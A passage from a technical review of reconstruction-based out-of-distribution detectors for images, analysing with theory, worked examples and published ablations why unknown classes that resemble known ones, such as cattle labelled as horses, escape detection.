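- known images that the detector rejected, many of them with heavy shadows and little recognisable content;
- OOD images that it accepted and whose categories are very close to CIFAR-10's, such as cars and ships;
- OOD images that it accepted and whose colours are very close to those of CIFAR-10 images.

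The cars and ships are weaker evidence than they seem, because CIFAR-10 has classes for automobiles and ships, so a photograph of a car shows a known class, not a similar unknown one. Several of the detector's test sets are general collections of scenes that may well contain cars and ships, and the benchmark counts every image in them as OOD. Some of the answers scored as mistakes may therefore be correct, as with the dogs in Tiny ImageNet that the standard test counted as OOD.

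The colour matches are more informative. A misleading label can't explain them, because the detector has no labels. It also works with features instead of pixels, which should have reduced the influence of colour but evidently didn't remove it. This may be because the 720 numbers include features from the early stages, where colour matters a lot. Colour may also have contributed to the cattle case, alongside the legs and tail that the MoodCat paper mentions.

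A diffusion-based detector that neither redraws the image nor uses a label also performs poorly on similar classes. *Geometry over Density* (2026) reports that the detector's AUROC is 54.7%, close to chance, on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, compared with 99.99% on faces against house numbers.

### Heart views in fetal ultrasound

In some applications, the unknown inputs naturally resemble the known ones. In *Dual Conditioned Diffusion Models for Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Mishra, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tried to separate heart images from other images in fetal ultrasound videos. They describe the heart as structurally very similar to other anatomy, such as the abdomen.

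The known classes are five standard views of the heart, and the unknown ones are the head, the abdomen and the femur. Mishra and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 5,000 heart images, conditioning it on a 128-number summary of each image and a label for the heart view. At test time, a separate classifier supplies the label. It is 88% accurate on heart images, but it can only output heart views, so it assigns one even to an image of a femur. The diffusion model then redraws the image, and the detector accepts the original if the cosine similarity between the classifier's features for the two versions is above 0.73.

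The detector had an AUROC of 77.6% on 4,309 heart images and 3,162 others. Mishra and colleagues also tested three earlier methods, two of which reconstruct the image. One copied every input, known or unknown, and reached 57.2%. The other, an unconditional diffusion model, generated an arbitrary heart view regardless of the input and reached 63.9%. The third method, which doesn't reconstruct the image, reached 64.6%.

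Mishra and colleagues don't report a false acceptance rate, but their other figures imply one. The detector's precision $P$ is 73.34%, and its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall $R$, is 74.29%. Recall is therefore

$$R = \frac{F_1 P}{2P - F_1} = \frac{0.7429 \times 0.7334}{2 \times 0.7334 - 0.7429} \approx 0.753.$$

If OOD is the positive class, the detector correctly rejected about 2,380 of the 3,162 OOD images and accepted the other 780, or 25%. It also rejected about 865 heart images, or 20%. These counts match the reported accuracy of 77.95%, whereas treating heart images as the positive class would give about 70%.

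The results aren't broken down by anatomy, so it's unclear how many of the 780 missed images show an abdomen. The test set has about 1,000 images of each of the three unknown classes. The misses could be spread evenly across these classes, or nearly all could be abdomens, in which case the detector would miss roughly three quarters of the class that Mishra and colleagues single out as similar. They discuss one OOD image with a similarity of 0.68, which the detector caught by a small margin.

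They also measured what each condition contributes. AUROC is 69.6% with neither condition, 75.3% with the label alone, 77.4% with the image summary alone and 77.6% with both. The label adds 5.7 points by itself but only 0.2 once the model has the image summary, although it still raises precision from 70.0% to 73.3%. Labelling errors may limit the benefit, because the classifier mislabels about 12% of heart images and the wrong label then steers the generator toward the wrong view.

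### Counterfeit prints with a plausible label

Atoki and colleagues tested their detector for copy detection patterns on counterfeits that look almost identical to genuine prints, and it still caught nearly all of them.

The dataset starts from 720 digital templates. The HP Indigo 5500 and the HP Indigo 7600 each produced a genuine print of every template. The dataset's creators then copied each genuine print on both printer models, which gives four kinds of fake. Atoki and colleagues trained only on genuine prints and tested on 144 new templates, or 288 genuine prints and 576 fakes.

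Most fakes get the label of the printer that made the original. Like the label "horse" for cattle, this label is wrong but fits better than the alternative. Even so, when the detector scored prints by squared error, it accepted only 1.0% of the fakes (6 of 576), but it also rejected 10.1% of the genuine prints.

All six accepted fakes were copies of 7600 prints, reprinted on a 7600. The matching printer model doesn't by itself explain why they passed, because the detector caught all 144 fakes made entirely on the 5500.

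The threshold may matter more. Atoki and colleagues used one threshold for both printers, set at one standard deviation above the average error on genuine validation prints. Errors on the 5500's prints vary more, which probably pushes the threshold higher than the 7600 needs. The detector rejected 18.0% of genuine prints from the 5500 and 2.1% of those from the 7600, which fits this explanation. An earlier detector separated genuine prints from fakes well within each printer's images, but with one threshold for both printers it accepted every fake copied from a 5500 and none copied from a 7600.

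The task is easier than recognising cattle in that the detector has the correct digital template and can compare its reconstruction with that instead of with the suspect image. The differences are probably also more widespread, because reprinting affects the whole pattern, while cattle and horses differ mainly in a few parts. Detection doesn't require masking the template, since the detector accepted just 0.5% of fakes without masking, though it also rejected 13.5% of genuine prints. An input can therefore be detected despite a plausible wrong label if it differs from the known class in a way that the score can measure.

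### Look-alike digits in simulated CT scans

Demircan-Tureyen, Lucka and van Leeuwen (2024) tested look-alikes more directly in *Exploring Out-of-distribution Detection for Sparse-view Computed Tomography with Diffusion Models*, and reported a separate result for each pair. Computed tomography (CT) builds an image of a slice through an object from X-ray measurements at many angles. Sparse-view CT uses fewer angles, which reduces the radiation dose, and a generative model can fill in the missing information. The model may do so incorrectly if the object is unlike its training data, so a detector for such objects would be useful.

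The experiments used simulated scans of MNIST digits, not patient scans. Demircan-Tureyen and colleagues trained each diffusion model on a single digit and tested it on three digits that look similar. The reconstruction is conditioned on the scan itself, without a class label. As the model removes noise, the procedure repeatedly adjusts the image to match the measurements $y$. The score compares $y$ with the measurements that the finished image would produce, and combines the results from 12 starting noise levels.

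The table gives the AUROC in percent for two groups of scans, one with 9, 12 or 18 angles and the other with 4, 5 or 6. The weighted columns show a modified score.

| Known digit | Unknown digit | 9–18 angles | 9–18 angles, weighted | 4–6 angles | 4–6 angles, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 95.1 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 7 | 73.4 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 88.9 |
| 4 | 9 | 89.6 | 83.6 | 75.8 | 75.7 |
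| 7 | 1 | 39.3 | 81.1 | 49.3 | 92.6 |
| 7 | 4 | 94.7 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 87.2 |
| 7 | 9 | 95.7 | 91.4 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| 8 | 3 | 99.0 | 94.6 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 94.3 | 86.8 |
| 8 | 9 | 92.2 | 90.3 | 86.9 | 85.6 |

Before weighting, most of the look-alikes are fairly easy to detect. The worst failure is in detecting a 1 when the known digit is 7. The AUROC is 39.3%, which is below chance, so a random 1 usually gets a lower outlier score than a random 7. A 1 is close to a 7 without its top bar, which makes this a clear case of shared parts. A 1 also has less ink than a 7, which probably lowers its squared error regardless of how well the model reconstructs it.

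When the known digit is 4, scanning from fewer angles makes 7s easier to detect but 9s harder. Demircan-Tureyen and colleagues suggest a different cause for each. With more angles, the scan holds enough information to rebuild a 7 even though the model was trained only on 4s. With fewer angles, the reconstruction depends more on the model, so the 7 comes out worse. The 9s become harder to detect because many handwritten 4s differ from a 9 only in a gap at the top, and a scan with less information makes that gap harder to see.

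Images further from the average 4 in the training data get higher scores, but conditioning on the scan weakens this correlation from 0.71 to 0.44. With the scan, many 7s score as low as real 4s.

To reduce this influence, Demircan-Tureyen and colleagues add the error from a second reconstruction, which starts from a noisy image based on the same scan but doesn't keep adjusting the picture to agree with $y$. This error gets the weight

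$$w = \frac{\|y - A\mu\|^2}{\|y\|^2 + \|A\mu\|^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average training image and $A$ turns an image into the measurements it would produce. The original error gets the weight $1 - w$. The more a scan differs from that of an average known digit, the less the score depends on the reconstruction that the scan has steered. (The weighted scores in the table also convert the measurements back into images before comparing them.)

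Weighting more than doubles the AUROC for 1s against 7s with 9 to 18 angles, but it doesn't help with 9s against 4s, where the difficulty comes from the digits themselves. It also makes some easy cases harder. With 4 to 6 angles, the AUROC for 3s against 8s falls by almost ten points, because some unusual 8s are far from the average 8 and start to look out-of-distribution.

The study used no labels, so it can't show the effect of a wrong one. But MoodCat and DiffGuard also condition on the test image, and the 7s show that a generator can reproduce an object it never trained on if its input holds enough information. MoodCat's encoder received most of the cattle picture, although its decoder received only the compressed code.

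## Theory: how shared features lower the error

MoodCat accepted cattle as a horse because of a weakness that is general to reconstruction-based detectors. When an unknown class shares features with a known one, choosing the label, redrawing the image and scoring the change can each lower the unknown class's reconstruction error.

### The label is the best available fit

Yang and colleagues assume that the label a classifier gives an OOD image is unrelated to what the image shows. If that were always true, the label would effectively be a random choice from the known classes, and redrawing the image to match it would usually change the image a lot.

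A classifier assigns an image to the known class that fits it best, so an unknown animal with hooves and a long tail tends to get the label of a known animal that has both. Most of the counterfeit prints likewise got the label of the printer whose output the forger had copied.

Let $e(x, j)$ be the reconstruction error when the generator redraws image $x$ under label $j$. A random label would give an average error of

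$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e(x, j).$$

If the classes with the highest scores also give the lowest reconstruction errors, the error for the predicted label is closer to the minimum, $\min_j e(x, j)$.

C2AE uses the minimum error itself. Oza and Patel argue that ideally no label fits an unknown image, so the image is reconstructed poorly under all $k$ labels. This is a much stricter condition than poor reconstruction under a typical label. Suppose, for illustration, that an unknown image's errors under ten labels are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 22 and standard deviation 4. The smallest of the ten averages about 15.8. With 100 known classes, the smallest averages about 12.0. Real errors under different labels are correlated, so the drop would be smaller in practice. Taking the minimum lowers the error less for known images, because their own label usually gives the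 smallest error.

So for the same generator and distance measure, C2AE's rule can never give an unknown image a higher error than using only the predicted label would. But the rule also protects known images that the classifier gets wrong from a high error, because the correct label is still among the $k$ that it tries.

### The generator keeps what already fits

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SR-OOD*, describe a detector that damages an image, repairs it and compares the result with the original. The damage consists of lowering the resolution or blacking out a rectangle, and the repair network trains only on known images. The detector uses no class labels, but its rationale rests on three hypotheses about generators that apply to class-conditioned ones too:

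- A well-trained decoder captures the features that its training images share.
- When the decoder receives the code of an OOD image, its output still has some of those features.
- Training a network to reproduce its input can make it concentrate on low-level features, such as colour, at the expense of meaning.

Sun and colleagues say that experiments support these hypotheses but that no theorem proves them. In their main illustration, the known images are faces and the OOD images show digits, apples and horses. The repair network turns an OOD image into a face with similar colours.

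If the hypotheses hold, the error comes mostly from features that the input has and the known classes lack. Sun and colleagues also claim that OOD data must have distinctive features of its own, since otherwise nothing could distinguish it from known data. This is a safe assumption for apples and faces, but for cattle and horses, the distinctive features may exist but take up very little of the picture. They also claim that house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs share many low-level features, so two datasets can share such features even when their classes are unrelated in meaning.

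The effect on the score is easiest to see with squared pixel error, which is a sum over pixels. Divide the picture into a region $S$ that is compatible with the label and a region $C$ that conflicts with it:

$$\|x - x'\|^2 = \sum_{i \in S}(x_i - x'_i)^2 + \sum_{i \in C}(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

The generator makes roughly the same errors in $S$ as it would on a known image, so only $C$ adds error. If a known image has an average error of $e_{\mathrm{ID}}$ and a conflict over the whole image would add $c$, a conflict over a fraction $f$ of the image gives an average error of about $e_{\mathrm{ID}} + fc$.

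If $e_{\mathrm{ID}} = 10$ and $c = 20$, a teapot labelled "horse" that conflicts with its label over 60% of the picture has an expected error of 22, while a cow with the same label that conflicts over 15% has an expected error of 13.

Real pictures don't divide into parts this neatly, because redrawing a head may also alter the neck, and measures such as DISTS don't simply add up pixel differences. The reasoning still applies to any measure that grows with the amount of change. For example, visible paws help MoodCat's generator rebuild a partly masked dog, but they also help it rebuild a wolf labelled "dog".

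### Training mismatches are easier than test mismatches

C2AE and MoodCat train on random wrong labels, but at test time they pair an unknown image with the label that fits it best. This difference between training and testing grows with the number of known classes. The most plausible wrong label for a horse (perhaps "deer") appears in one of every nine mismatched training pairs when there are ten known classes, but only one of every 99 when there are 100. A longer list of known classes is also more likely to include a close match for an unknown animal.

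MoodCat's hinge loss partly compensates by concentrating on difficult pairs, but the known classes limit how difficult those pairs can be. If no two known classes are as alike as cattle and horses, the model never trains on a mismatch that subtle.

C2AE's training errors resembled its test errors on house numbers, but that dataset is a favourable case. Oza and Patel randomly chose six digits as known and four as unknown, so on average an unknown digit was about as close to the known digits as the known digits were to each other. The result gives little information about an unknown class that is unusually close to one known class.

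An experiment without a generator shows how poorly such training can transfer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboard and porcupine, and added a third "OOD" class of cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as OOD, since they resemble cups, but couldn't do so accurately for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. It had learned what separates porcupines from cups, and hamsters mostly fall on the porcupine side.

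### A worked example

The following invented numbers show how strongly a modest drop in error affects detection. Suppose that reconstruction errors are normally distributed, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 for known images. Two unknown classes each have a standard deviation of 4, but the mean is 22 for the dissimilar class and 13 for the similar class.

The difference between a random OOD error and a random ID error is also normal, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

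$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\mathrm{OOD}} - \mu_{\mathrm{ID}}}{5}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For FPR95, the threshold that accepts 95% of known images is $10 + 1.645 \times 3 \approx 14.9$.

| Unknown class | Mean error | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dissimilar | 22 | 99.2% | 3.9% |
| Similar | 13 | 72.6% | 68.6% |

The detector is nearly perfect on the dissimilar class but accepts more than two thirds of the images from the similar one. If similar images make up a tenth of the OOD test set, the overall AUROC is still 96.5% and the FPR95 is 10.3%. In that case, about two thirds of the falsely accepted images are from the similar class.

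Suppose the detector sets its threshold as C2AE does, using wrongly labelled training images in place of unknown ones. If the reconstruction errors on those images match those of the dissimilar class and the assumed share of unknown images is one half, the threshold with the lowest expected error rate is about 15.4. At this threshold, the expected acceptance rate for unknown images is 5%, but the detector accepts 73% of images from the similar class.

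More consistent redrawing would help somewhat. Halving every standard deviation while keeping the means the same would raise AUROC on the similar class to 88.5% and lower FPR95 to about 40%.

### When unknown images are easier to redraw

In this example, similar images still have a higher average error than known ones. The order can also reverse. Javid and colleagues explain how this happens in a diffusion model without class labels by separating two influences on the error.

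Take a clean image $x$ and add noise to get $x_t = ax + b\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise and $a$ and $b$ set the mixture. Many clean images could have produced the same $x_t$. The ideal denoiser for known data returns the average of all the known images that could have done so, weighted by their probability:

$$D_p(x_t) = \mathbb{E}_p[x \mid x_t].$$

The denoiser in this analysis has the lowest possible mean squared error on known images, so the flaw is in reconstruction error itself and more training could not remove it.

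Let $V_p$ be the average squared error of this denoiser on known images. For comparison, imagine an ideal denoiser $D_q$ that had trained on the OOD data, and let $V_q$ be its average error on that data. The detector has only $D_p$, so its error on an OOD image is

$$x - D_p = (x - D_q) + (D_q - D_p).$$

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because $D_q$ is the mean of the OOD images that could have produced $x_t$. Subtracting the average error on known images leaves

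$$\Delta = \underbrace{(V_q - V_p)}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\|D_q - D_p\|^2}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

The mismatch term, which is never negative, measures how much the denoiser for known data differs from the ideal one for OOD data. The difficulty term compares how hard known and OOD images are to denoise, each with its own ideal denoiser, and can be positive or negative. If OOD images are sufficiently easier to denoise, $\Delta$ is negative and their average error is lower than that of known images.

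Similar classes should have a small mismatch term, since the same denoiser nearly suits both. Which class has the lower error then depends mainly on which is easier to denoise, and that is unrelated to which one was in the training data.

Javid and colleagues give a simple case in which both distributions are normal and have the same mean. In one dimension, with variances $\sigma_p^2$ for known data and $\sigma_q^2$ for OOD data, the gap is

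$$\Delta = \kappa^2(\sigma_q^2 - \sigma_p^2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{b^2}{a^2\sigma_p^2 + b^2}.$$

The denoiser pulls every input towards the mean, and $\kappa$ is the strength of that pull. $\kappa$ is near 0 with little noise, when the denoiser almost copies its input, and 1 with pure noise, when the denoiser returns the mean. OOD data that varies less than the known data is closer to the mean, so the denoiser moves it less and its error is lower.

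To measure the two terms in real models, Javid and colleagues trained a denoiser on house numbers and compared it with denoisers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. House numbers were much easier to denoise, and the mismatch term offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage. Images of house numbers therefore got lower errors than the known photographs.

House numbers aren't a similar class, and Javid and colleagues didn't measure the terms for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. But their analysis fits the results they list for DDPM-OOD, an earlier detector based on diffusion reconstruction. Its AUROC is 61.8% when CIFAR-10 is the known data and 46.2% when CIFAR-100 is. Swapping the two datasets reverses the sign of the difficulty term but leaves the mismatch term positive, so a small mismatch would produce this kind of asymmetry.

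### Two sheets and the space between them

A second model from Javid and colleagues places OOD images between two groups of known images. The known images lie on two parallel sheets a distance $w$ apart, half on each, and the OOD images lie on a third sheet exactly midway between them. Images vary in the same way along all three sheets, so only their position perpendicular to the sheets distinguishes OOD images from known ones. For example, the outer sheets could represent horses and deer, and the middle sheet an animal with features of both.

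Put the known sheets at positions $-w/2$ and $w/2$. Let $u$ be the noisy image's position across the sheets, measured in standard deviations of the noise, and let $\zeta = aw/b$ be the distance between the known sheets in the same units. The ideal denoiser predicts the position

$$\frac{w}{2}\tanh\left(\frac{\zeta u}{2}\right).$$

The function $\tanh$ runs from $-1$ to $1$, so the prediction always falls between the two known sheets.

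Heavy noise hides which sheet an image came from, so the denoiser predicts a position near the middle. This is right for the OOD images and wrong by $w/2$ for the known ones. With light noise, the denoiser can usually identify the correct sheet for a known image, but it also places an OOD image on one of the two known sheets, which is wrong by $w/2$. The gap $\Delta$ therefore runs from $-w^2/4$ with very heavy noise to $w^2/4$ with very light noise. Numerical evaluation shows that $\Delta$ changes sign at $\zeta \approx 2.1$, when the known sheets are about two standard deviations of noise apart.

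The reversal is a consequence of averaging. A blend of two known classes isn't itself a known image, but it is the best guess when either class is possible. (The denoiser's uncertainty about the sheet can still give the OOD images away, which is part of the motivation for DUO's second signal.)

Javid and colleagues also computed errors for less regular arrangements in 16 dimensions, with OOD images centred among two or four clusters of known images. With four clusters, letting the known images vary along more directions lowered the AUROC of reconstruction error from about 61% to 30%, because the known images became harder to denoise while the OOD images stayed as compact as before. With two clusters at the same noise level, the OOD images didn't tend to have lower errors than the known ones in any arrangement they tried, so this reversal isn't a general property of clustered data.

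### The same model with a label

The following extension of the two-sheet model to a generator with a class label is derived here and does not come from Javid and colleagues.

If the ideal denoiser is given a label $y$ that specifies one of the two sheets, it returns $\mathbb{E}_p[x \mid x_t, y]$, the average over that sheet alone. All images on that sheet have the same coordinate perpendicular to the sheets, so the denoiser predicts this coordinate at every noise level. An image at distance $r$ from the specified sheet therefore has an extra error of exactly $r^2$.

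| Image | No label, very heavy noise | No label, very light noise | With a label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known, correct label | $w^2/4$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| OOD, midway | $0$ | $w^2/4$ | $w^2/4$ |
| Known, wrong label | no label | no label | $w^2$ |

Conditioning on the label removes the reversal at every noise level, an advantage over unconditional redrawing. But an unknown class's extra error shrinks with the square of its distance to the chosen class, so a class half as far away has a quarter of the extra error.

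The three earlier arguments all appear in this model. If the classifier picks the nearer sheet, any OOD image between the two sheets is at most $w/2$ from that sheet, so its extra error is at most $w^2/4$. An image a tenth of the way from the horse sheet to the deer sheet has an extra error of $0.01w^2$ under "horse" and $0.81w^2$ under "deer". Choosing between the two labels at random would give an average of $0.41w^2$, 41 times the extra error under the classifier's choice. A scorer trained on known images with wrong labels learns from mismatches of $w^2$, at least four times as large as the extra error of any image between the sheets under the classifier's label.

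Wrongly labelled known images also affect the threshold. If the classifier mislabels more than 5% of known images, a threshold that accepts 95% of them has to be at least $w^2$, so it also accepts every OOD image between the sheets. The classifier in most of MoodCat's CIFAR-10 tests was 95.02% accurate, almost exactly at this limit, and the one for CIFAR-100 was 76.65% accurate. Actual detectors do much better than the model predicts, probably in part because misclassified images often already look somewhat like the wrong class. Both kinds of labelling still matter. Gao and colleagues changed both at once by giving DiffGuard true labels for known images and random labels for OOD ones, which raised its AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 89.9% to 98.3%.

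Among other things, the model leaves out features that an unknown class may have but no known class does, such as an elephant's trunk. Such a feature puts the image at some distance $h$ from both sheets, perpendicular to the line between them, and adds $h^2$ to the error under either label. The total extra error is then $r^2 + h^2$, and both terms are small when the unknown class is similar to a known one.

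Unknown images may also differ from known ones in ways that the known class already allows, such as colour or pose. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of known images in one such direction, and $s$ the unknown image's distance from the class average in that direction. By the formula for normal distributions above, the gap becomes

$$r^2 + h^2 + \kappa^2(s^2 - \sigma^2).$$

With light noise, $\kappa$ is near 0 and the denoiser copies colour and pose almost unchanged, so they add little to the error. With more noise, this last term can bring the reversal back. Suppose $a = b = 1$ and known horses vary with $\sigma^2 = 4$ in each of 100 directions. Then $\kappa = 0.2$, and known horses have an average error of $100 \times 0.04 \times 4 = 16$ from these directions alone. An unknown animal that is average in all 100 directions has none of this error, so it looks less suspicious than known horses do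 on average unless $r^2 + h^2$ is more than 16. A label therefore prevents the reversal caused by confusing two classes, but not the reversal caused by unknown images being closer to average than known ones.

Finally, actual generators don't move the image all the way to the named class. If the output covers only a fraction $g$ of the distance, the extra error is $g^2r^2$, so going halfway cuts it to a quarter of $r^2$. DiffGuard's guidance scale in effect adjusts $g$. However, strong guidance also distorts real horses, which the ideal denoiser in this model never does.

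### Features that the classifier never learned

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on known classes often can't tell a cow from a horse, though the argument so far has assumed that the detector can. Training favors features that separate the known classes from each other, and these may not include the features that separate a new class from all of them. In their example, a network that distinguishes cars from trucks may confidently call a dog a truck if the dog matches some of the features it uses for trucks.

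Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The training hadn't required the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped heavily. A standard detector that measures distance in this feature space had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

Li and colleagues also tried to find the best result that any detector using such features could achieve. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier to separate known from OOD features, using examples of both, which a real detector would not have. The classifier still made errors on difficult datasets. A non-linear classifier might use the same features better, so they go too far in calling these errors irreducible. The experiment does show that the relevant information is often missing or hard to extract.

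How far this applies to redrawing depends on where the detector uses the classifier. All three detectors rely on it to some extent, but a poor label can make an unknown image easier to catch. If a network trained on cars and trucks labels a dog as a truck, a generator that draws trucks properly has to change almost everything in the image. The mistake is then obvious in the redrawn picture, even though it wasn't in the classifier's features. If a network labels a dog as a cat, the label is wrong but visually close, and the generator can keep the fur and the four legs. Redrawing therefore helps most with the dissimilar classes in Li and colleagues' argument and least with the similar ones.

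C2AE depends more heavily on the classifier because its decoder uses the classifier's frozen encoder. If the encoder gives a dog and a cat identical codes, the decoder produces the same image for both. C2AE compares that image with the original pixels, so the details of the dog that the encoder lost still add to the error. But the encoder also loses details of known cats, such as their markings and pose, which raises their errors too. The dog's error can therefore be hard to distinguish from the ordinary reconstruction errors of cats.

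The argument applies fully when the classifier produces the score, as in DiffGuard on CIFAR-10 and the fetal ultrasound detector. A classifier that lacks the necessary features can't detect the change, however well the image is redrawn.

MoodCat avoids this because its encoder and scorer are separate from the protected classifier. But its scorer still trains mainly on known classes, and it needs only the features that expose wrong labels among them. Horns, for example, would be of little use to the scorer unless they helped expose a wrong label during training.

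General measures such as DISTS and LPIPS use networks trained on many more classes, which should make missing features less common. Li and colleagues found that classifier-based detectors improve with scale, but slowly. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, their linear classifier had an error (one minus its AUROC) of more than 5% on a difficult set of OOD classes.

A detector needs both the right features and a way to choose which ones to use. In one study, choosing the best features for a particular OOD dataset raised the AUROC of a distance-based detector by more than ten points on average, but the features that worked best for one dataset made detection worse on others. A fixed similarity measure has much the same problem. When a cow is redrawn as a horse, a small change around the head should count heavily and a change in the grass hardly at all, but for another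 unknown class the important change might be somewhere else.

Li and colleagues have a separate objection to generative models. Such a model estimates $p(x)$, how probable an image is among known images, but detection depends on the ratio $p(x \mid \mathrm{OOD})/p(x)$, which also requires the image's probability among OOD images. In their one-dimensional example, known data has mean 0, OOD data has mean 2, and both have a variance of 1. A model that fits the known data perfectly assigns $-2$ and $2$ the same probability, although $2$ is far more likely to be OOD. Its AUROC is 85.5%. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, assigns lower probability to larger values and reaches 92.1%.

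Class-conditioned detectors don't estimate $p(x)$, but they too learn only from known classes unless given extra data. In the two-sheet model, the error $r^2$ is the same on both sides of the named sheet, whether or not an unknown class lies there. An unusual horse and an ordinary cow can be equally far from the average horse, so distance alone can't distinguish them.

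## Experiments that change the label, the mask or the scorer

If shared features lower the error at several steps, changing one step at a time should show how much each matters. Yang and colleagues did this for MoodCat's label, scorer and mask, and Gao and colleagues did it for several parts of DiffGuard. Almost all their results are averages over whole OOD datasets, so any conclusion about cattle is an inference.

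### MoodCat without a label

Yang and colleagues replaced MoodCat's class-conditioned generator with one that receives no label. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, AUROC fell from 89.57% to 63.62%, and FPR95 rose from 41.95% to 86.94%. With the datasets swapped, AUROC fell from 87.76% to 52.48%, and FPR95 rose from 50.17% to 96.74%. Random scores would give an FPR95 of 95%, so the detector without a label performed at about chance level in the swapped test.

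The 87.76% comes from a version of MoodCat that also trained on unlabelled Tiny ImageNet pictures. Yang and colleagues don't say whether the version without a label also trained on them. The full detector reaches 85.91% without them, so removing the label still lowers the score by at least 33 points.

Conditioning therefore helps a great deal, but the experiment may remove the trained scorer as well as the generator's label. MoodCat's scorer learns from known images redrawn under wrong labels, which a generator that takes no label can't produce. The paper doesn't specify which scorer was used in this test. If it was the two general similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS, the result should be compared with the 74.78% those measures reach on images redrawn under a label. In that case, about 11 of the 26 points lost on CIFAR-100 come from redrawing the images without a label, and the other 15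 from losing the trained scorer.

The average AUROC could also rise by 26 points without any improvement on cattle, a look-alike class, because cattle contribute only a hundredth of it.

### The same pictures under different scorers

In the next test, Yang and colleagues kept the generator and changed only how MoodCat compares the two pictures. They used CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, with no extra training data.

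| Scorer | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DISTS | 72.14% | 82.03% |
| LPIPS | 73.93% | 76.62% |
| LPIPS and DISTS | 74.78% | 76.06% |
| Trained mismatch classifier | 89.13% | 42.80% |
| All three | 89.57% | 41.95% |

The trained classifier accounts for nearly all of the performance, and adding both general measures to it gains less than half a point. So the overall visual change between the two pictures is a fairly weak signal on CIFAR-100, and most of the useful information is in something that only the trained classifier can find.

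There are at least two candidates for what that is. The classifier may have learned which differences matter, such as a changed head, and which to ignore. Or it may simply be checking the original image against the label, with little help from the redrawn picture. A scorer trained on the original and the label alone would separate these explanations, but Yang and colleagues don't report one. (Part of the gap may also be specific to small images, which LPIPS and DISTS may not suit.)

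Yang's *Appendix*, the supplement to the MoodCat paper, gives the trained classifier's results on all six OOD datasets. The full detector's AUROC is more than 6 points higher than the classifier's on house numbers and textures, but less than 1 point higher on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. General similarity measures therefore help when the OOD images look very different from the known ones, but add almost nothing when they are also small photographs of objects.

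Extra training data produced a similar pattern. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, also training the mismatch classifier on Tiny ImageNet pictures raised its AUROC by 6.8 points on textures and 4.6 on house numbers, but by only 2.2 on CIFAR-100, the smallest of the six gains. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the smallest gain was on CIFAR-10, at 1.8 points. It would explain this pattern if the extra mismatches are mostly crude, since MoodCat never redraws an extra picture under the label the classifier prefers for it. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, though, and the CIFAR pair may be harder to improve for other reasons.

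### Masking adds about a point

Yang and colleagues trained one generator on masked images and another on complete ones, then tested both with and without masks.

| Training images | Test images | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | Complete | 90.79% | 40.67% |
| Complete | Randomly masked | 90.99% | 38.57% |
| Randomly masked | Complete | 91.52% | 37.74% |
| Randomly masked | Randomly masked | 91.78% | 36.15% |

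Masking raises AUROC by one point in total. Masking only the training images gives about 0.7 of that point, and masking the test image as well adds under 0.3. These results suggest that masking works mostly as data augmentation, which improves the generator without helping to detect many more unknown images. They give little support to the main argument for masking, which was that hiding part of the test image lets the label influence the reconstruction more.

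In Yang's second comparison, the random mask helped even less, raising AUROC from 91.26% without a mask to 91.66%. Hiding a fixed 30% of the image gave 91.56%, and hiding the same share in scattered patches gave 91.34%. Shuffling the image instead of masking it lowered AUROC to 88.73%, which Yang attributes to broken continuity within the image.

None of these masks is designed to cover the parts that distinguish an unknown class from a known one. A mask that always covers the head could therefore have a larger effect than the small average found with these masks, but it would also make real horses harder to redraw.

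### How strongly the label acts

A label can do very little for detection when the gradients that guide the model towards it are weak. Gao and colleagues tested the classifier-guided version of DiffGuard on ImageNet with and without the two techniques that strengthen its gradients, the clean-image estimate and the random cut-outs. Without either, DiffGuard's AUROC averaged 55.59% over four OOD datasets. The cut-outs alone raised it to 71.79%, the clean-image estimate alone to 75.15%, and both together to 76.64%.

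The detector used the same labels in all four versions, so the 21-point difference is direct evidence that detection depends on how much the labels change the pictures. In Gao and colleagues' examples, guidance towards a wrong label made no visible change until they added at least one of the techniques. These results don't show that even stronger guidance would help with look-alikes, because a cow can already match much of the label "horse" before any guidance begins.

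Other settings involve a compromise. Gao and colleagues tried two rules for stopping the inversion, one based on PSNR and the other on DISTS. The best PSNR threshold gave an AUROC of 72.29% on Species, a dataset of living things outside ImageNet's classes, but only 52.28% on ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because classifiers get them wrong. A DISTS threshold gave 61.20% and 67.73% on the same two datasets. Using both rules produced the best average over the four datasets, 72.27%, without matching the better rule on either of these two. (For each dataset, these figures use whichever of three similarity measures worked best, so they are somewhat optimistic.)

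In the classifier-free version, guiding only the regions with high activation worked better than guiding the whole image, but guiding too small a region hurt detection. Of the settings between 5 and 100 denoising steps, 25 worked best, possibly because each extra guided step distorts known images further.

### True labels for known images, random labels for the rest

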